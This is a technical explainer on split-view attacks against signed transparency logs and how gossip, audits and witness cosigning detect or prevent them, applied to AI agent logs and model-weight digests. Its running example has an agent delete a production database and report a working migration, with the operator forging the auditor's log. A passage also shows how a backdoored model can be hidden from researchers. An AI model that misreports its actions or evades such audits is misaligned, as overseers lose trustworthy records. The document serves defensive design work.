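Most operators know in advance who might want to check their logs, such as a customer, an insurer or a regulator. They can send each checkpoint straight to that party, with a timestamp token if the exact time matters. A checkpoint of about 200 bytes every minute comes to less than 300 kilobytes a day, so sending it to several parties takes very little bandwidth. But a party that only stores what it receives can't tell whether the log writer has sent somebody else a conflicting checkpoint.

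## How can one log show different histories to different parties?

An auditor who keeps every checkpoint and demands a consistency proof for each new one can still receive a false history. In the eight-entry run, the operator gives its engineers the true entries 7 and 8 because they need them to repair the damage. It writes a different ending for the auditor and signs both versions.

| Position | Engineers' history | Auditor's history |
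|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | The original entries | The original entries |
| 7 | A command that deletes the production database | A query that counts rows in the test database |
| 8 | The agent reports the deletion | The agent reports that the migration works |

The two trees differ only in the branch above the last two entries. Write N(7-8) for the engineers' version of that branch and N(7-8)′ for the auditor's. The roots are then

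R8 = H(N(1-4) || H(N(5-6) || N(7-8)))

R8′ = H(N(1-4) || H(N(5-6) || N(7-8)′))

Both parties now run the usual checks.

| Check | Engineers | Auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on the checkpoint | Valid for size 8 and root R8 | Valid for size 8 and root R8′ |
| Inclusion proof for entry 7 | L8, N(5-6) and N(1-4) lead to R8 | L8′, N(5-6) and N(1-4) lead to R8′ |
| Consistency proof from size 6 | N(5-6), N(7-8) and N(1-4) give R6 and R8 | N(5-6), N(7-8)′ and N(1-4) give R6 and R8′ |

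Every check passes. The auditor's consistency proof shows that its log extends the first six entries, but the engineers' log extends them too. Reading all eight entries wouldn't help the auditor, because they hash to R8′. A promised checkpoint schedule wouldn't help either, because the auditor's log grows on time.

Somebody has to compare the two checkpoints to detect the fork. They have the same size but different roots, so they can't cover the same entries. If the engineers' log has since grown to nine entries, its root is R9 = H(R8 || L9). To connect the auditor's checkpoint to that root, the operator would need a value that gives R9 when hashed with R8′, which would mean finding two different inputs with the same hash.

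### A model digest that only one customer sees

Suppose a developer publishes model weights and logs the digest of each release. A customer hashes the downloaded file and asks for an inclusion proof. Whoever controls the log's signing key can give this customer an altered model, perhaps one with a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers), and add its digest to a branch that nobody else receives. Both checks pass, because the file matches the digest and the proof leads to a signed root. Researchers who test every release in the public branch never learn that the altered model exists.

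Hof and Carle (2017), in *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability*, describe the same attack on Linux software updates. They add that the attacker can also hide an update by leaving it out of the victim's branch. For example, a customer might never see the entry that withdraws an unsafe version of a model.

They also describe a "hidden version" attack, which needs no fork. The attacker openly logs a malicious version 1.2.1, offers it only to the victim, and immediately releases a clean version 1.3.0 to everybody. Hardly anyone else installs the bad version, but its entry is in everyone's copy of the log, so a monitor can raise an alarm about two releases in quick succession. If the attacker forked the log instead, a monitor that never received the malicious branch could not find the bad version's digest.

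Only customers who download the weights can make these checks. A customer who uses a hosted model has no file to hash, so the developer could serve them a different model without forking the log.

### Why the operator can't merge the branches again

Mazières and Shasha (2002) studied a file server that its users don't trust. In their design, if the server hides even one of a user's changes from another user, the two will never again see each other's changes. They called this property fork consistency. Li, Krohn and colleagues (2004) built a working file system around it, described in *Secure Untrusted Data Repository (SUNDR)*.

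SUNDR users sign their own operations. In a simplified version that Li and colleagues use to explain the idea, each signature covers the new operation and the complete history before it. Suppose users A and B share a history of three operations, and A then changes a file. The server hides the change, so B reads the old file and signs the three shared operations plus this read. A has signed the same three plus the change, so neither history extends the other.

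Each user's software rejects any history that lacks that user's last operation. After the server shows A and B different histories, each signs only extensions of the history they were shown. If the server later shows B a new operation by A, B finds that the history A signed includes a change B never saw and omits B's own read. To avoid detection, the server must therefore keep the two histories separate permanently.

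If A accepts a change by B, they had identical views at least until B made it. Li and colleagues call this the strongest integrity possible without a trusted party online. Without one, if A makes a change and disconnects, and B connects later without knowing that A was there, the server can discard A's change.

A signed log works similarly if each verifier remembers its latest checkpoint. An auditor who has accepted R8′ will accept only logs that begin with the same eight entries. The operator can add identical entries to both branches, but the roots will never match again because each root depends on its branch's version of entry 7. The operator must then send every later checkpoint to the right party, and one engineer who forwards a checkpoint to the auditor can expose the fork.

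The operator can still hide a split more easily than SUNDR's server can. People who share files expect to see each other's changes, whereas an auditor and an insurer may have no contact until there is a dispute. Li and colleagues suggest a trusted "time stamp box" that updates one file every five seconds. Users who see its updates know that the server can't have shown them different histories for more than the last five seconds. Readers of a log need something similar, such as a shared witness.

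The parties must also keep a record of what they last saw. SUNDR assumes that users know their own last operation. If an auditor replaces a computer and loses the old checkpoints, the operator can switch the auditor to the branch shown to the engineers without anyone noticing.

### Two signatures as proof

Two signed checkpoints of the same size with different roots are evidence against whoever holds the signing key. Anyone with the public key can check the two signatures and compare the two hashes. They don't need to see any log entries, so the operator can't object that the log is confidential. Nobody without the signing key can produce such a pair, so a verifier can't frame an honest operator.

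Chuat, Szalachowski and colleagues (2015), in *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs*, call inconsistent signed checkpoints the only perfect evidence that a log is misbehaving. They check that checkpoints of equal size have equal roots and that a later checkpoint is not smaller than an earlier one. A failed consistency proof is weaker evidence because Certificate Transparency logs don't sign these proofs, so whoever passed the proof on could have damaged it.

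Comparing checkpoints of different sizes takes slightly more work. If the auditor has R8′ and the engineers have R9, an engineer can supply R8 and L9. Anyone can confirm that these hash to R9, so R8 is the root of the first eight entries under the nine-entry checkpoint. But the operator also signed R8′ as the root of the first eight entries, so the two checkpoints conflict.

This evidence doesn't show which history is true or why the fork happened. In February 2017, Andrew Ayer, who runs a monitor for certificate logs, found two checkpoints of sizes 90,161 and 90,167 from a log run by the company Venafi. No valid consistency proof connected them. In the discussion under Ayer (2017), *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs*, Venafi explained that an outage at its cloud provider had stopped its backups at 17:38 while the log kept growing. That night, a replacement machine restored the old backup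 and signed a checkpoint from it. Venafi stopped the machine after about two minutes, but nine monitors had already received the checkpoint.

Ben Laurie, who co-wrote the Certificate Transparency specification, argued for keeping the log if Venafi could show that every certificate in the wrong tree was now in the right one. Ayer objected that monitors would raise an alarm whenever they encountered the bad checkpoint, and that a log's signature can't be withdrawn. Chrome disqualified the log, as Sleevi (2017) announced in *Upcoming Log Removal*.

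A hardware fault can cause similar damage. In *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK*, Ayer (2021) describes a log of more than 65 million certificates in which one flipped bit made a signed root disagree with the entries. The operator couldn't repair the log because it had already published that root. In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer says the checks are meant to catch malicious logs, but in practice logs have failed them because of innocent mistakes.

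Before a machine restored from a backup signs anything for an AI log, its operator should compare the log with the last checkpoint an outsider received.

### Stale views, broken promises and parallel logs

Other failures can leave the auditor just as ignorant of the deletion without any fork.

| Situation | What the auditor receives | Do the log's checkpoints conflict? | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
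| Split view | A log with a harmless entry 7 | Yes | Comparing checkpoints |
| Stale view | An old checkpoint for entries 1 to 6 | No | A newer checkpoint from somebody else |
| Broken promise | The same log as everyone else, without a promised entry | No | The signed promise and a missing inclusion proof |
| Parallel log | A different log with its own key | No | Knowing beforehand which log is the right one |

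A stale view is the beginning of the full log, so the operator can later bring the auditor up to date without revealing any inconsistency. Laurie and colleagues allow a certificate log to serve a checkpoint as old as its maximum merge delay, the time it has to include a certificate after promising to do so. A bad certificate can therefore be in use for up to twice that delay before anyone can audit it. But if the operator puts a new date on old data, for example by signing size 8 at 14:30 and size 6 at 15:00, the two signatures prove that it broke the second rule of Chuat and colleagues.

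If a certificate log never adds a certificate that it promised to include, everyone sees the same incomplete tree, so comparing checkpoints doesn't reveal the omission. To detect it, the holder of the promise has to request an inclusion proof after the deadline. A newer interface for certificate logs has no merge delay between the promise and the certificate's inclusion, according to the certificate authority Let's Encrypt (2025).

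*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, an IETF standard by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, likewise requires a log service to register a statement before it releases a receipt, which contains a signed inclusion proof. If a service issues a receipt for the approval in entry 5 and then shows the auditor a log without that entry, it has signed two conflicting trees. The failure is then a split view rather than a broken promise, and comparing the receipt with the auditor's log can reveal it.

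Comparing one log's checkpoints can't reveal a parallel log. Suppose the operator records the deletion in one log and the harmless query in another, each with its own name and key. Each log shows the same entries to everyone who reads it. The standard identifies a service by its public key, so signatures under two keys belong to two services and can't contradict each other.

Edgecombe (2016), in *Izenpe test and production logs use the same key*, reported the opposite case, in which the certificate authority Izenpe ran two logs under one key. Edgecombe submitted a certificate to the test log and received a promise to log it, which browsers would accept as coming from the production log. More than 24 hours later, the certificate was entry 17,891 in the test log and missing from the production log.

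Izenpe admitted the mistake and closed the test log. Ayer argued in reply to Edgecombe that Certificate Transparency would be worthless if operators could excuse a conflicting checkpoint by attributing it to another log. Sleevi (2016) reports in *Upcoming CT Log Removal* that Chrome removed the production log for presenting two conflicting views.

An operator may keep separate logs for different customers to protect their privacy, so a second log does not by itself prove wrongdoing. The operator can validly give this explanation when two logs use different keys, so the parties have to agree before a run which key its log will use. If the operator names the recorder in a signed manifest, as Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest, an auditor should check that other parties have the same manifest, because the operator could give each of them a different one.

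### What "non-equivocation" means in a paper on AI evidence

Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, proposes signed audit records of a fixed size for uses such as clinical trials, and links them in a hash chain. The paper proves a property that it calls non-equivocation. The definition takes the form of a game in which an attacker produces two sequences of records, S and S′, and wins if

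S ≠ S′ and Link(S) = Link(S′)

where Link computes the final value of the hash chain. Kao bounds the attacker's chance of winning by n times the chance of finding two inputs with the same hash, where n is the length of the longer sequence.

Let S be the engineers' eight entries and S′ the auditor's. The sequences differ, but their final hashes also differ, so the operator loses the game even though it has deceived the auditor. The definition doesn't cover an operator who signs two histories, because it includes no signatures and no verifiers who receive different histories.

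The theorem does support the narrower conclusion that two parties with the same final hash have the same records. Comparing final hashes is therefore a valid check, but somebody still has to do it. Kao assumes that an outside service can store short digests. Such a service could make the comparison possible, but the theorem doesn't include it.

The proof also has a small gap when the sequences have different lengths. Tracing both chains back from their common final hash leads either to two different inputs with the same hash or to an input whose hash is the all-zero starting value. The paper's assumption excludes only the first. No known input hashes to all zeros under SHA-256, so the gap has no practical effect. Including the length in the final hash would close it.

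Birkholz and colleagues define equivocation as giving different parties inconsistent proofs, with conflicting claims about the statement at a given position. The operator's two versions of entry 7 fit this definition. *Right to History*, a 2026 paper on PunkGo, a system for recording agents' actions, lists equivocation as a threat. According to the paper, PunkGo can export its roots but doesn't yet have a mechanism for outsiders to compare them.

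## How can a split view be detected or prevented?

Comparing the engineers' root R8 with the auditor's R8′ would expose the fork, but the engineers and the auditor may never be in contact. They need to see each other's checkpoints through a channel the operator doesn't control, or have a third party that would notice both branches.

### Gossip

In gossip, the parties who receive checkpoints share them with each other and check that they are consistent. The designers of Certificate Transparency expected all browsers to gossip with one another but left the method to a later document, according to Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* (2023).

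Chuat and colleagues designed a way for browsers to compare checkpoints without contacting each other. A browser adds the largest checkpoint it has seen to an ordinary encrypted request, and the website replies with the largest one it has seen, so websites carry checkpoints from one visitor to the next. Neither side has to keep smaller checkpoints, because once a consistency proof connects a small tree to a larger one, any checkpoint that conflicts with the small tree also conflicts with the larger one. In a second version, each message contains two checkpoints and the proof that connects them, so browsers contact the log less often. That also makes it harder for an eavesdropper to work out which browsers gossip.

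*Aggregation-Based Certificate Transparency Gossip* (Dahlberg, Pulls and colleagues, 2018) proposed that routers copy any unencrypted checkpoints passing through them and send the copies to a separate computer. That computer later requests proof from the log that the checkpoints are consistent, using a connection that the log's operator can't link to the router. The operator of a dishonest log therefore can't tell which branch to show. The researchers traced routes from about 3,500 networks, which represent 40 per cent of the IPv4 address space, and concluded that a few well-placed routers could protect a large share of users. But the method needs unencrypted checkpoints, and most traffic is becoming encrypted. It also can't protect someone whose whole connection the attacker controls.

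A split view is harder to detect when the suspected server also carries all messages between its users, as in a chat app. In *Fortress* (Kucherenko, Chase and Ghosh, 2026), users sign the checkpoint they received and forward it to their contacts through the server. The server can't forge those signatures. However, when a user loses her phone and starts again with a new key, the server could hand out a false key in her name and cut her off from everyone else.

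In Fortress, she therefore meets one contact in person, for instance to scan a code, and recovers a trustworthy state from that contact's phone. Each of her other contacts accepts her new key only after a majority of the people around her have confirmed it. The paper proves that either all users end up with the same data or an honest user obtains evidence that anyone can check, provided the server hasn't compromised users too close together in the network of contacts. The proof assumes that every user is online in every round, so the protocol isn't ready for use.

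### Why browsers did not adopt it

Gossip between browsers is difficult because they have no standard way to find and contact one another, and many are behind home routers or firewalls. The IETF worked on a document with several gossip designs but abandoned it after it became complicated. According to Educated Guesswork in 2023, no browser was known to have ever implemented gossip. Gossip is easier between monitors because they are few and already known to one another.

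How much privacy users lose depends on what the parties exchange. A log's signed promise to include a certificate covers only that certificate, so anyone who forwards the promise reveals which website they visited. A checkpoint covers millions of certificates and reveals much less, which is why Chuat and colleagues exchange only checkpoints. But a log could still track visitors by signing a slightly different checkpoint for each one and recognising it when it comes back. Log policies therefore limit how many checkpoints a log may issue in a given period, as Dahlberg and colleagues explain.

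Requesting an inclusion proof directly from the log is worse for privacy because it reveals both the visitor's internet address and the certificate to the log's operator.

### Auditing the log's promises

A client can instead report a promise to a monitor, which looks for the entry in its own copy of the log. If the deadline has passed and the entry isn't there, the log has either broken its promise or shown the monitor a different branch. In the thread that Ayer started about Venafi's fork, Sleevi pointed out that a log could make a promise on a branch, abandon the branch and never include the certificate. Only the people who held that promise would know about it.

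Chrome audits promises for a small random share of connections. According to Educated Guesswork, what it sends depends on the user's setting for Safe Browsing, Chrome's protection against dangerous sites. With the default setting, the browser checks whether Google has a record of the promise, using a query that hides it among a group of others. It uploads the certificate, its promises and the site's name only if Google should have a record of the promise but doesn't. With enhanced protection, it uploads these for every connection in the sample, and with Safe Browsing off, it doesn't audit any connections.

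Suppose that each use of a hidden certificate has a chance p of being in the sample, independently of the others. One use escapes with probability 1 - p, and all n uses escape with probability (1 - p)^n. The chance that the audit detects at least one of them is therefore

1 - (1 - p)^n

With p = 1 per cent and n = 100, the chance of escape is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, so the chance of detection is about 63 per cent.

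| Uses of the hidden certificate | Chance of detection at p = 1% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |
| 459 | 99% |

Sampling works well against an attacker who deceives thousands of people but poorly against one who deceives a single person once. The formula also assumes the reports arrive. An attacker who controls the victim's connection can impersonate a website and then block the report to Google, which reduces p to zero for that victim.

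Cryptography can prevent much of the loss of privacy. *Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (2017) describes how a browser can prove that it holds a valid promise to log a certificate and that the certificate is missing from the log, without revealing which certificate it is. The proof is about 330 kilobytes and takes five seconds to produce and three to check, which is tolerable because browsers would rarely need one.

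### Who cheated, the log or the certificate authority?

The authority that issued a hidden false certificate, the log that concealed it, or both may be responsible. In their formal analysis, Treitz and Künnemann asked whether the evidence would identify everyone responsible and nobody else. They modeled Certificate Transparency and its extensions in Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks while assuming the cryptography can't be broken. Tamarin either proved each property or found an attack against it.

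| Method | Can a monitor prove that the log hid an entry? | Can it prove that the authority issued a false certificate? |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate Transparency alone | No | Only if the logs are honest |
| Gossip of checkpoints to the monitor | Yes | Only if the logs are honest |
| Auditing of promises and certificates | Yes | Yes |

All the positive results assume an honest monitor that knows which certificates are genuine.

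In an attack on gossip, a dishonest log gives a browser a checkpoint and a valid inclusion proof for a certificate. The browser forwards the checkpoint to the monitor, but the log shows the monitor a different tree without that certificate. The monitor finds that the trees conflict and correctly identifies the log as dishonest. However, it has received only hashes, which don't show whether the certificate was false or legitimate, so it can't determine whether the certificate authority also cheated. In auditing, the browser sends the certificate with the authority's signature, so the monitor can compare it with what the website's owner ordered.

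A dishonest monitor can still receive a false certificate and do nothing. Treitz and Künnemann show that signed receipts would solve this. If the browser requires a receipt before proceeding, the website's owner can later prove that the monitor had the certificate. They present the receipts as a demonstration rather than a finished design.

Current browsers get only part of these guarantees, because even Chrome audits just a sample. A certificate needs promises from at least two of the seven or eight log operators that the browser trusts, and an attacker can choose which two. Any two operators that collude with an authority can therefore hide a certificate from everyone but the victim. Adding operators to the trusted list makes this attack easier unless the browser also requires more promises.

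The same limit applies to R8 and R8′ in the eight-entry run. To find out what the agent did, the auditor also needs the engineers' version of entry 7 and evidence from outside the log that this version is the true one.

### Witness cosigning

Gossip and auditing expose a fork after someone has relied on it. Witness cosigning can prevent one, because verifiers reject any checkpoint signed by too few witnesses. The usual procedure today follows *tlog witness*, a specification from C2SP, a community project for cryptographic formats. Suppose a witness last cosigned the example log at size 6.

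1. The log sends the witness its new checkpoint, for size 8 and root R8, with the old size, 6, and a consistency proof.
2. The witness checks the log's signature with the public key it has on file. It rejects logs and keys that it doesn't know.
3. It checks that the old size matches the latest checkpoint it cosigned for this log. For a log that it has never cosigned, the old size must be zero.
4. It checks the consistency proof from its stored root, R6, to R8.
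5. It stores the new checkpoint and returns its own signature, called a cosignature.
6. The log attaches the cosignatures to the checkpoint and hands it out. A verifier accepts the checkpoint if it has enough valid cosignatures from witnesses on the verifier's own list.

The witness will then refuse R8′, whatever old size the operator gives with it, just as it would refuse a log that had been truncated and then extended with new entries.

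The verifier doesn't need to contact anyone to check the cosignatures. Cosigning therefore protects people even when the attacker controls their internet connection, and it doesn't reveal to the log or the witnesses what anyone is checking.

An honest witness that loses its latest checkpoint is as dangerous as a dishonest one. After a reset, its stored size is zero, so it will cosign whichever branch the operator sends first. An operator who knows about the reset can get the witness to sign R8′ even if it signed R8 the day before.

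### How many cosignatures are enough?

Suppose there are n witnesses, of which f are dishonest and will sign anything, and verifiers require t cosignatures. For two conflicting checkpoints to pass, each needs t signatures, or 2t in total. Since there are only n witnesses, at least 2t - n of them must have signed both. No honest witness signs both, so the fork is impossible if

2t - n > f

With n = 10 witnesses, f = 3 of them dishonest, and a threshold of t = 7 cosignatures, a fork fails because at least 2 × 7 - 10 = 4 witnesses would have to sign both checkpoints, and only the three dishonest ones are willing. With t = 6, the fork succeeds. The operator shows one branch to three honest witnesses and the other to the remaining four, and the three dishonest witnesses sign both, so the branches have six and seven cosignatures.

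A higher threshold reduces availability. If t = 7 and the three dishonest witnesses refuse to sign, all seven honest ones have to respond. If each is online 99 per cent of the time and their outages are independent, all seven are available 93 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent each, this falls to 70 per cent. If all ten witnesses cooperate, at least seven respond 99.9 per cent of the time even at 95 per cent each.

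The log can keep going when f witnesses refuse to cosign only if t ≤ n - f. Combined with the rule against forks, this requires n > 3f, so the log needs at least ten witnesses to tolerate three dishonest ones. If k honest witnesses may also be offline at the same time, n must be greater than 3f + 2k. For f = 3 and k = 2, the log needs at least 14 witnesses, with a threshold of 9 cosignatures.

| Witnesses (n) | Dishonest (f) | Cosignatures required (t) | How many may fail to sign |
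|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 10 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| 10 | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| 14 | 3 | 9 | 5 |

If verifiers require a cosignature from every witness, one honest witness is enough to prevent a split view, as the row with nine dishonest witnesses shows. But any witness can then halt the log by going offline.

The rule also assumes that everyone uses the same list of witnesses. If clients and monitors trust entirely different witnesses, the log can show the two groups of witnesses different trees, and nobody will notice. A participant described this problem on the mailing list of Sigsum, a project that builds logs of software signatures.

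Different thresholds cause a similar problem. If the threshold is a for clients and b for monitors, the condition becomes a + b - n > f. The Hacker News user agwa gives the example of clients that accept 3 cosignatures out of 10, in which case monitors have to require 8. That works only if all ten witnesses are honest. If three are dishonest, monitors would need more than ten cosignatures, so they cannot make up for the clients' low threshold.

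Cosignatures don't stop a log from showing a monitor an old checkpoint, because the old one has genuine cosignatures too. Sigsum's *2021 08 31 checkpoint timestamp continued* (2021) records a discussion of this problem. One participant thought that finding every checkpoint would be too much of a burden for monitors. Another suggested putting the checkpoints into a second log, but the objection was that monitors would then have to know they were all seeing the same second log. A signed timestamp is simpler, because the monitor can reject any checkpoint older than, say, an hour.

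### From ten witnesses to thousands

*Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) aims to make witness groups so large that nobody could corrupt enough of them. With more than 3,000 witnesses, a log could withstand 1,000 that collude. But 3,000 separate signatures take too long to collect and check, and in the paper's tests that approach became impractical beyond about 256 witnesses.

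Their system, CoSi, arranges the witnesses in a tree. Each witness combines its signature with those from the branches below it and passes the result upwards, until the log has a single signature of about 100 bytes for the whole group. The signature lists any missing witnesses, so that verifiers can take their absence into account. CoSi collected signatures from 8,000 witnesses in about two seconds, with simulated network delays of 200 milliseconds per round trip, and the researchers tested it with up to 33,000. Adding it to a Certificate Transparency log took 315 lines of code.

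Syta and colleagues mention half of the witnesses as a possible threshold. That ensures that many outsiders see a forged statement, but it doesn't rule out a fork. If t is half of n, the minimum overlap between two groups of signers, 2t - n, is zero, so the log can get each branch signed by a different half even if every witness is honest.

*Think Global, Act Local* (Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues, 2020) describes a protocol for smaller groups. The log broadcasts each checkpoint to the witnesses, which check a proof that it is consistent with what they have. If the proof fails, a witness can pass it and both checkpoints to an auditor. Verifiers ask the witnesses directly for their recent checkpoints and accept the newest one that enough of them have signed. The witnesses never have to communicate with each other, and each verifier can set its own policy, such as requiring a particular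 witness's signature.

They prove the same quorum rule in different notation, and also prove a minimum uptime for honest witnesses. If three of ten witnesses are dishonest, the honest ones must be up 100 per cent of the time. They consider that unrealistic, so they simulated fewer dishonest witnesses, with uptimes between 85 and 99 per cent.

With 100 milliseconds of delay on every message, getting enough witnesses to accept a checkpoint took 0.3 to 0.5 seconds in two of the three scenarios. The third had few witnesses, a quarter of them dishonest, so the log often had to try again and the process took 3.1 seconds. A verifier needed about 0.2 seconds and 17 to 145 kilobytes of data to collect the cosigned checkpoints. A harness that waits for a quorum before deleting a database would therefore delay the deletion by a few seconds at most, as long as enough witnesses are online.

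### Witnesses in use in 2026

There are few independent public witnesses. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes two networks that grew out of work by Google's TrustFabric team. OmniWitness cosigned several public logs, including those for Go software packages, Android and Sigstore, but its volunteers found it hard to keep their software and lists of logs up to date. Its successor, ArmoredWitness, uses small devices with open hardware and software that custodians around the world plug in, and fifteen are in place.

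However, TrustFabric operates the network. Fifteen devices that run one team's software may amount to a single witness for the quorum rule, because a mistake or a hostile update could affect them all. transparency.dev acknowledges this and wants more independent organisations to take part.

Several other services are still at the testing stage. In spring 2026, Google ran a development witness and a staging witness and was preparing one for production. It warned that it might reset the development witness without notice, which makes that witness unsuitable for any serious quorum. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* lists a staging witness and a testing witness, which the company plans to support until December 2029. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes another staging service, which has uptime monitoring but doesn't alert anyone by phone when it fails. These witnesses take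 their lists of logs from a shared site, witness-network.org, where operators can apply to have a log witnessed. Geomys also offers a test, described in *Witness Uptime Monitoring*, that submits a checkpoint to a witness and checks that it returns a fresh, valid signature.

The services share C2SP's formats. *Transparency Log Cosignatures* defines a cosignature as a statement that the signer verified the consistency of a checkpoint or of part of a tree. *tlog checkpoint* forbids logs from signing inconsistent checkpoints and recommends that they sign with ML-DSA-44, a signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. An ML-DSA-44 signature takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for the common scheme Ed25519. Seven ML-DSA-44 cosignatures add about 17 kilobytes to a checkpoint, or 24 megabytes a day at one checkpoint per minute.

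### How public logs have failed

Ayer counts 23 failures of certificate logs between 2016 and 2025, 16 of which put the log permanently out of use. Only four were forks, all caused by mistakes in configuration or recovery. These mistakes include the shared key at Izenpe, Venafi's restored backup and an operator connecting a test log to a production data store, which made two of its logs fail in 2020. More often, logs failed to include certificates as promised, omitting them in six cases and including them too late in another five.

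Ayer's recommendations apply equally to agent logs. A log should issue a promise only after it has signed and stored a tree containing the entry. It should keep its data in plain numbered files instead of a database, and use a lock that detects a reused key or a second program writing to the same log. Ayer estimates that these measures would have prevented 12 to 18 of the 23 failures.

A log can also fail without a fork. One example is Yeti 2022, a log run by the certificate authority DigiCert. On 30 June 2021, Andrew Ayer's monitor downloaded its first 65,569,149 entries, computed the root and found that it didn't match the signed one. Ayer traced the mismatch to the hash of entry 65,562,066, which differed from the correct value by one bit. Everybody saw the same damaged log, and the monitor detected the error only because it reads every entry and recomputes the root.

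The error also made the log appear to have broken its promise to include the certificate. The certificate was there for anyone to read, but an auditor who searched the tree for its correct hash would not find that hash. *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome* (O'Brien, 2021) reports no evidence that DigiCert was at fault. Chrome retired the log three weeks later. Existing certificates kept working because each had promises from several logs, as *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* explains.

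Copies held by others have made some damage repairable. Let's Encrypt's *Oak 2022* (2022) reports that 370 entries in one of its logs were corrupted, and that its engineers retrieved the correct data from Google's copy. A bug in new software put incorrect data into two entries of a log run by IPng Networks, which retired the affected part in September 2025, about two weeks after the log's launch.

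### What changes for private agent logs?

An agent's log has perhaps three outside readers, such as a customer, an insurer and an auditor. Gossip is much easier for them than it was for browsers, because they know each other's addresses and can agree in a contract to forward every checkpoint they receive. Each checkpoint is only a few hundred bytes. If they forget to forward them, they can still compare their stored checkpoints after an accident, since the operator can't merge the branches again. But if there is only one reader, it has nobody to compare with, and the operator can show it any history without needing a split view.

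Sampling is unsuitable for so few readers. A thousand browsers may encounter the same false certificate, which gives sampling many chances to catch it. An agent's deletion of a production database happens only once, so at a sampling rate of p = 1 per cent, the audit would miss that entry 99 times out of 100. Anyone who holds receipts for an agent's actions should therefore have the auditor check every one. To limit what the auditor learns, the holder can send each entry's hash and position instead of its content.

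For chatbot conversations, the second reader can be another device belonging to the same person. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that public auditing doesn't suit private conversations. Ordinary logs also can't distinguish a malicious fork from the branches that users create when they edit a prompt or regenerate an answer. VCT records all of a user's conversations, including branches and deletions, in a tree whose root both the user and the provider sign. The user's phone and laptop exchange these roots over an encrypted channel. If the provider has shown the two devices different histories, the user has proof signed by the provider. In a test with 21 kilobytes of text, the security data added 0.9 per cent to storage. A person with only one device would still need an outside witness.

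Witnesses can cosign a private log without reading its entries, because they need only its checkpoints, as in Mih's IETF draft. A witness still learns how many entries the log has and when it grows, which shows how busy the agent is. To hide this, an operator can issue checkpoints at fixed times and add dummy entries.

Three or four witnesses may be enough if the log's readers act as witnesses themselves. With four witnesses, requiring three cosignatures rules out a fork even if one witness is dishonest, and the log can continue with one witness offline. If everyone trusts the same auditor, that auditor can be the only witness, but the log then stops whenever the auditor's machine is down.

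Public witnesses can serve only a limited number of agent logs. IPng Networks limits its testing witness to ten requests per second. If that limit covers all logs together, the witness could serve about 600 agent logs that each submit a checkpoint every minute, or 36,000 that each submit one every hour.

The larger difference is that nobody routinely reads the entries in an agent's log. On the web, cosignatures ensure that monitors see the same log as browsers, and the monitors look for false certificates. A witness to an agent's log would cosign it whether entry 7 held the harmless query or the deletion. If the engineers and the auditor both insist on cosigned checkpoints, the operator can't keep two branches, but it can still put the query in the witnessed log and give the engineers the true command in an ordinary file. The engineers could expose this by comparing the file with the log,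 but they work for the operator.

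## What can a thief of the signing key do, and what limits the damage?

A valid signature shows only that someone used the log writer's key. A thief who has copied the key can sign a false ending for the eight-entry run on any computer, without accessing the operator's machines again, and the operator's own copy of the log is unchanged. A carefully built system uses several keys, so how much the thief gains depends on which one was stolen.

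| Stolen key | What a thief can do with it | What limits the thief |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's key, which signs its reports | Send false reports, such as a new entry 8 | The log adds them at the end, after the genuine entries |
| Harness's key, which signs entries | Invent tool calls and approvals, with any date written inside | The entries still need a place in the log |
| Checkpoint key, which signs the log's size and root | Show one victim a secret fork, give false entries an early position, or announce a false new key | Checkpoints that outsiders already hold |
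| Witness's key | Cosign a fork | Somebody must first sign the fork with the checkpoint key |
| Shared secret, in a log with message authentication codes | Rewrite any entry and recompute every later code | A copy of the newest code held elsewhere |

The checkpoint key is usually the most valuable. With it, a thief can give one customer an altered model and a private branch that contains its digest, and the developer will see nothing unusual. The thief doesn't need to have read the log. To extend the first six entries of the example, the thief needs only the hashes N(1-4) and N(5-6), which both appear in the consistency proof that the operator sends to auditors.

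If a log is protected by a shared secret, every verifier can forge entries without stealing anything, and neither the log's operator nor a verifier can prove to a court which of them wrote an entry. Fernandez reduces this problem by having each person sign their own decisions before they go into the keyed chain. Somebody with the chain's secret could still remove a refusal from the middle of the log and repair the links, but couldn't forge anyone's approval without that person's own key.

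### Why a signature can't date an entry

To check a signature, a verifier needs the text, the signature and the public key. None of these shows when the text was signed. A thief who gets the key on Thursday can sign an approval dated Monday, and it will verify just as if it had been signed on Monday. The theft therefore casts doubt on honest entries too, because the verifier can't distinguish them from forgeries.

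The time at which an outsider received a checkpoint covering an entry can serve as the missing date. If that was before the thief could have had the key, the entry can still be trusted. Suppose the auditor received a checkpoint for entries 1 to 6 at 14:10 and another for all eight at 15:10.

| Earliest possible theft | Entries 1 to 6 | Entries 7 and 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 16:00 | Keep their standing | Keep their standing |
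| 14:40 | Keep their standing | In doubt |
| 13:00 | In doubt | In doubt |

If the theft happened at 14:40, the thief could have written entries 7 and 8 and sent the second checkpoint. The auditor still knows that nobody has changed the two entries since 15:10, but not whether the operator wrote them.

If nobody knows when the key was stolen, the log can be trusted only up to the last moment the key was demonstrably safe. If the intruder used a flaw introduced by Monday's software update, everything signed since Monday is in doubt, even if the intruder's files are dated Wednesday.

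Mih therefore recommends that witnesses keep every checkpoint, because the latest may already be the thief's by the time anyone discovers the theft. The 15:10 checkpoint alone wouldn't show how long the log was at 14:10, and so wouldn't show which entries are older than the theft.

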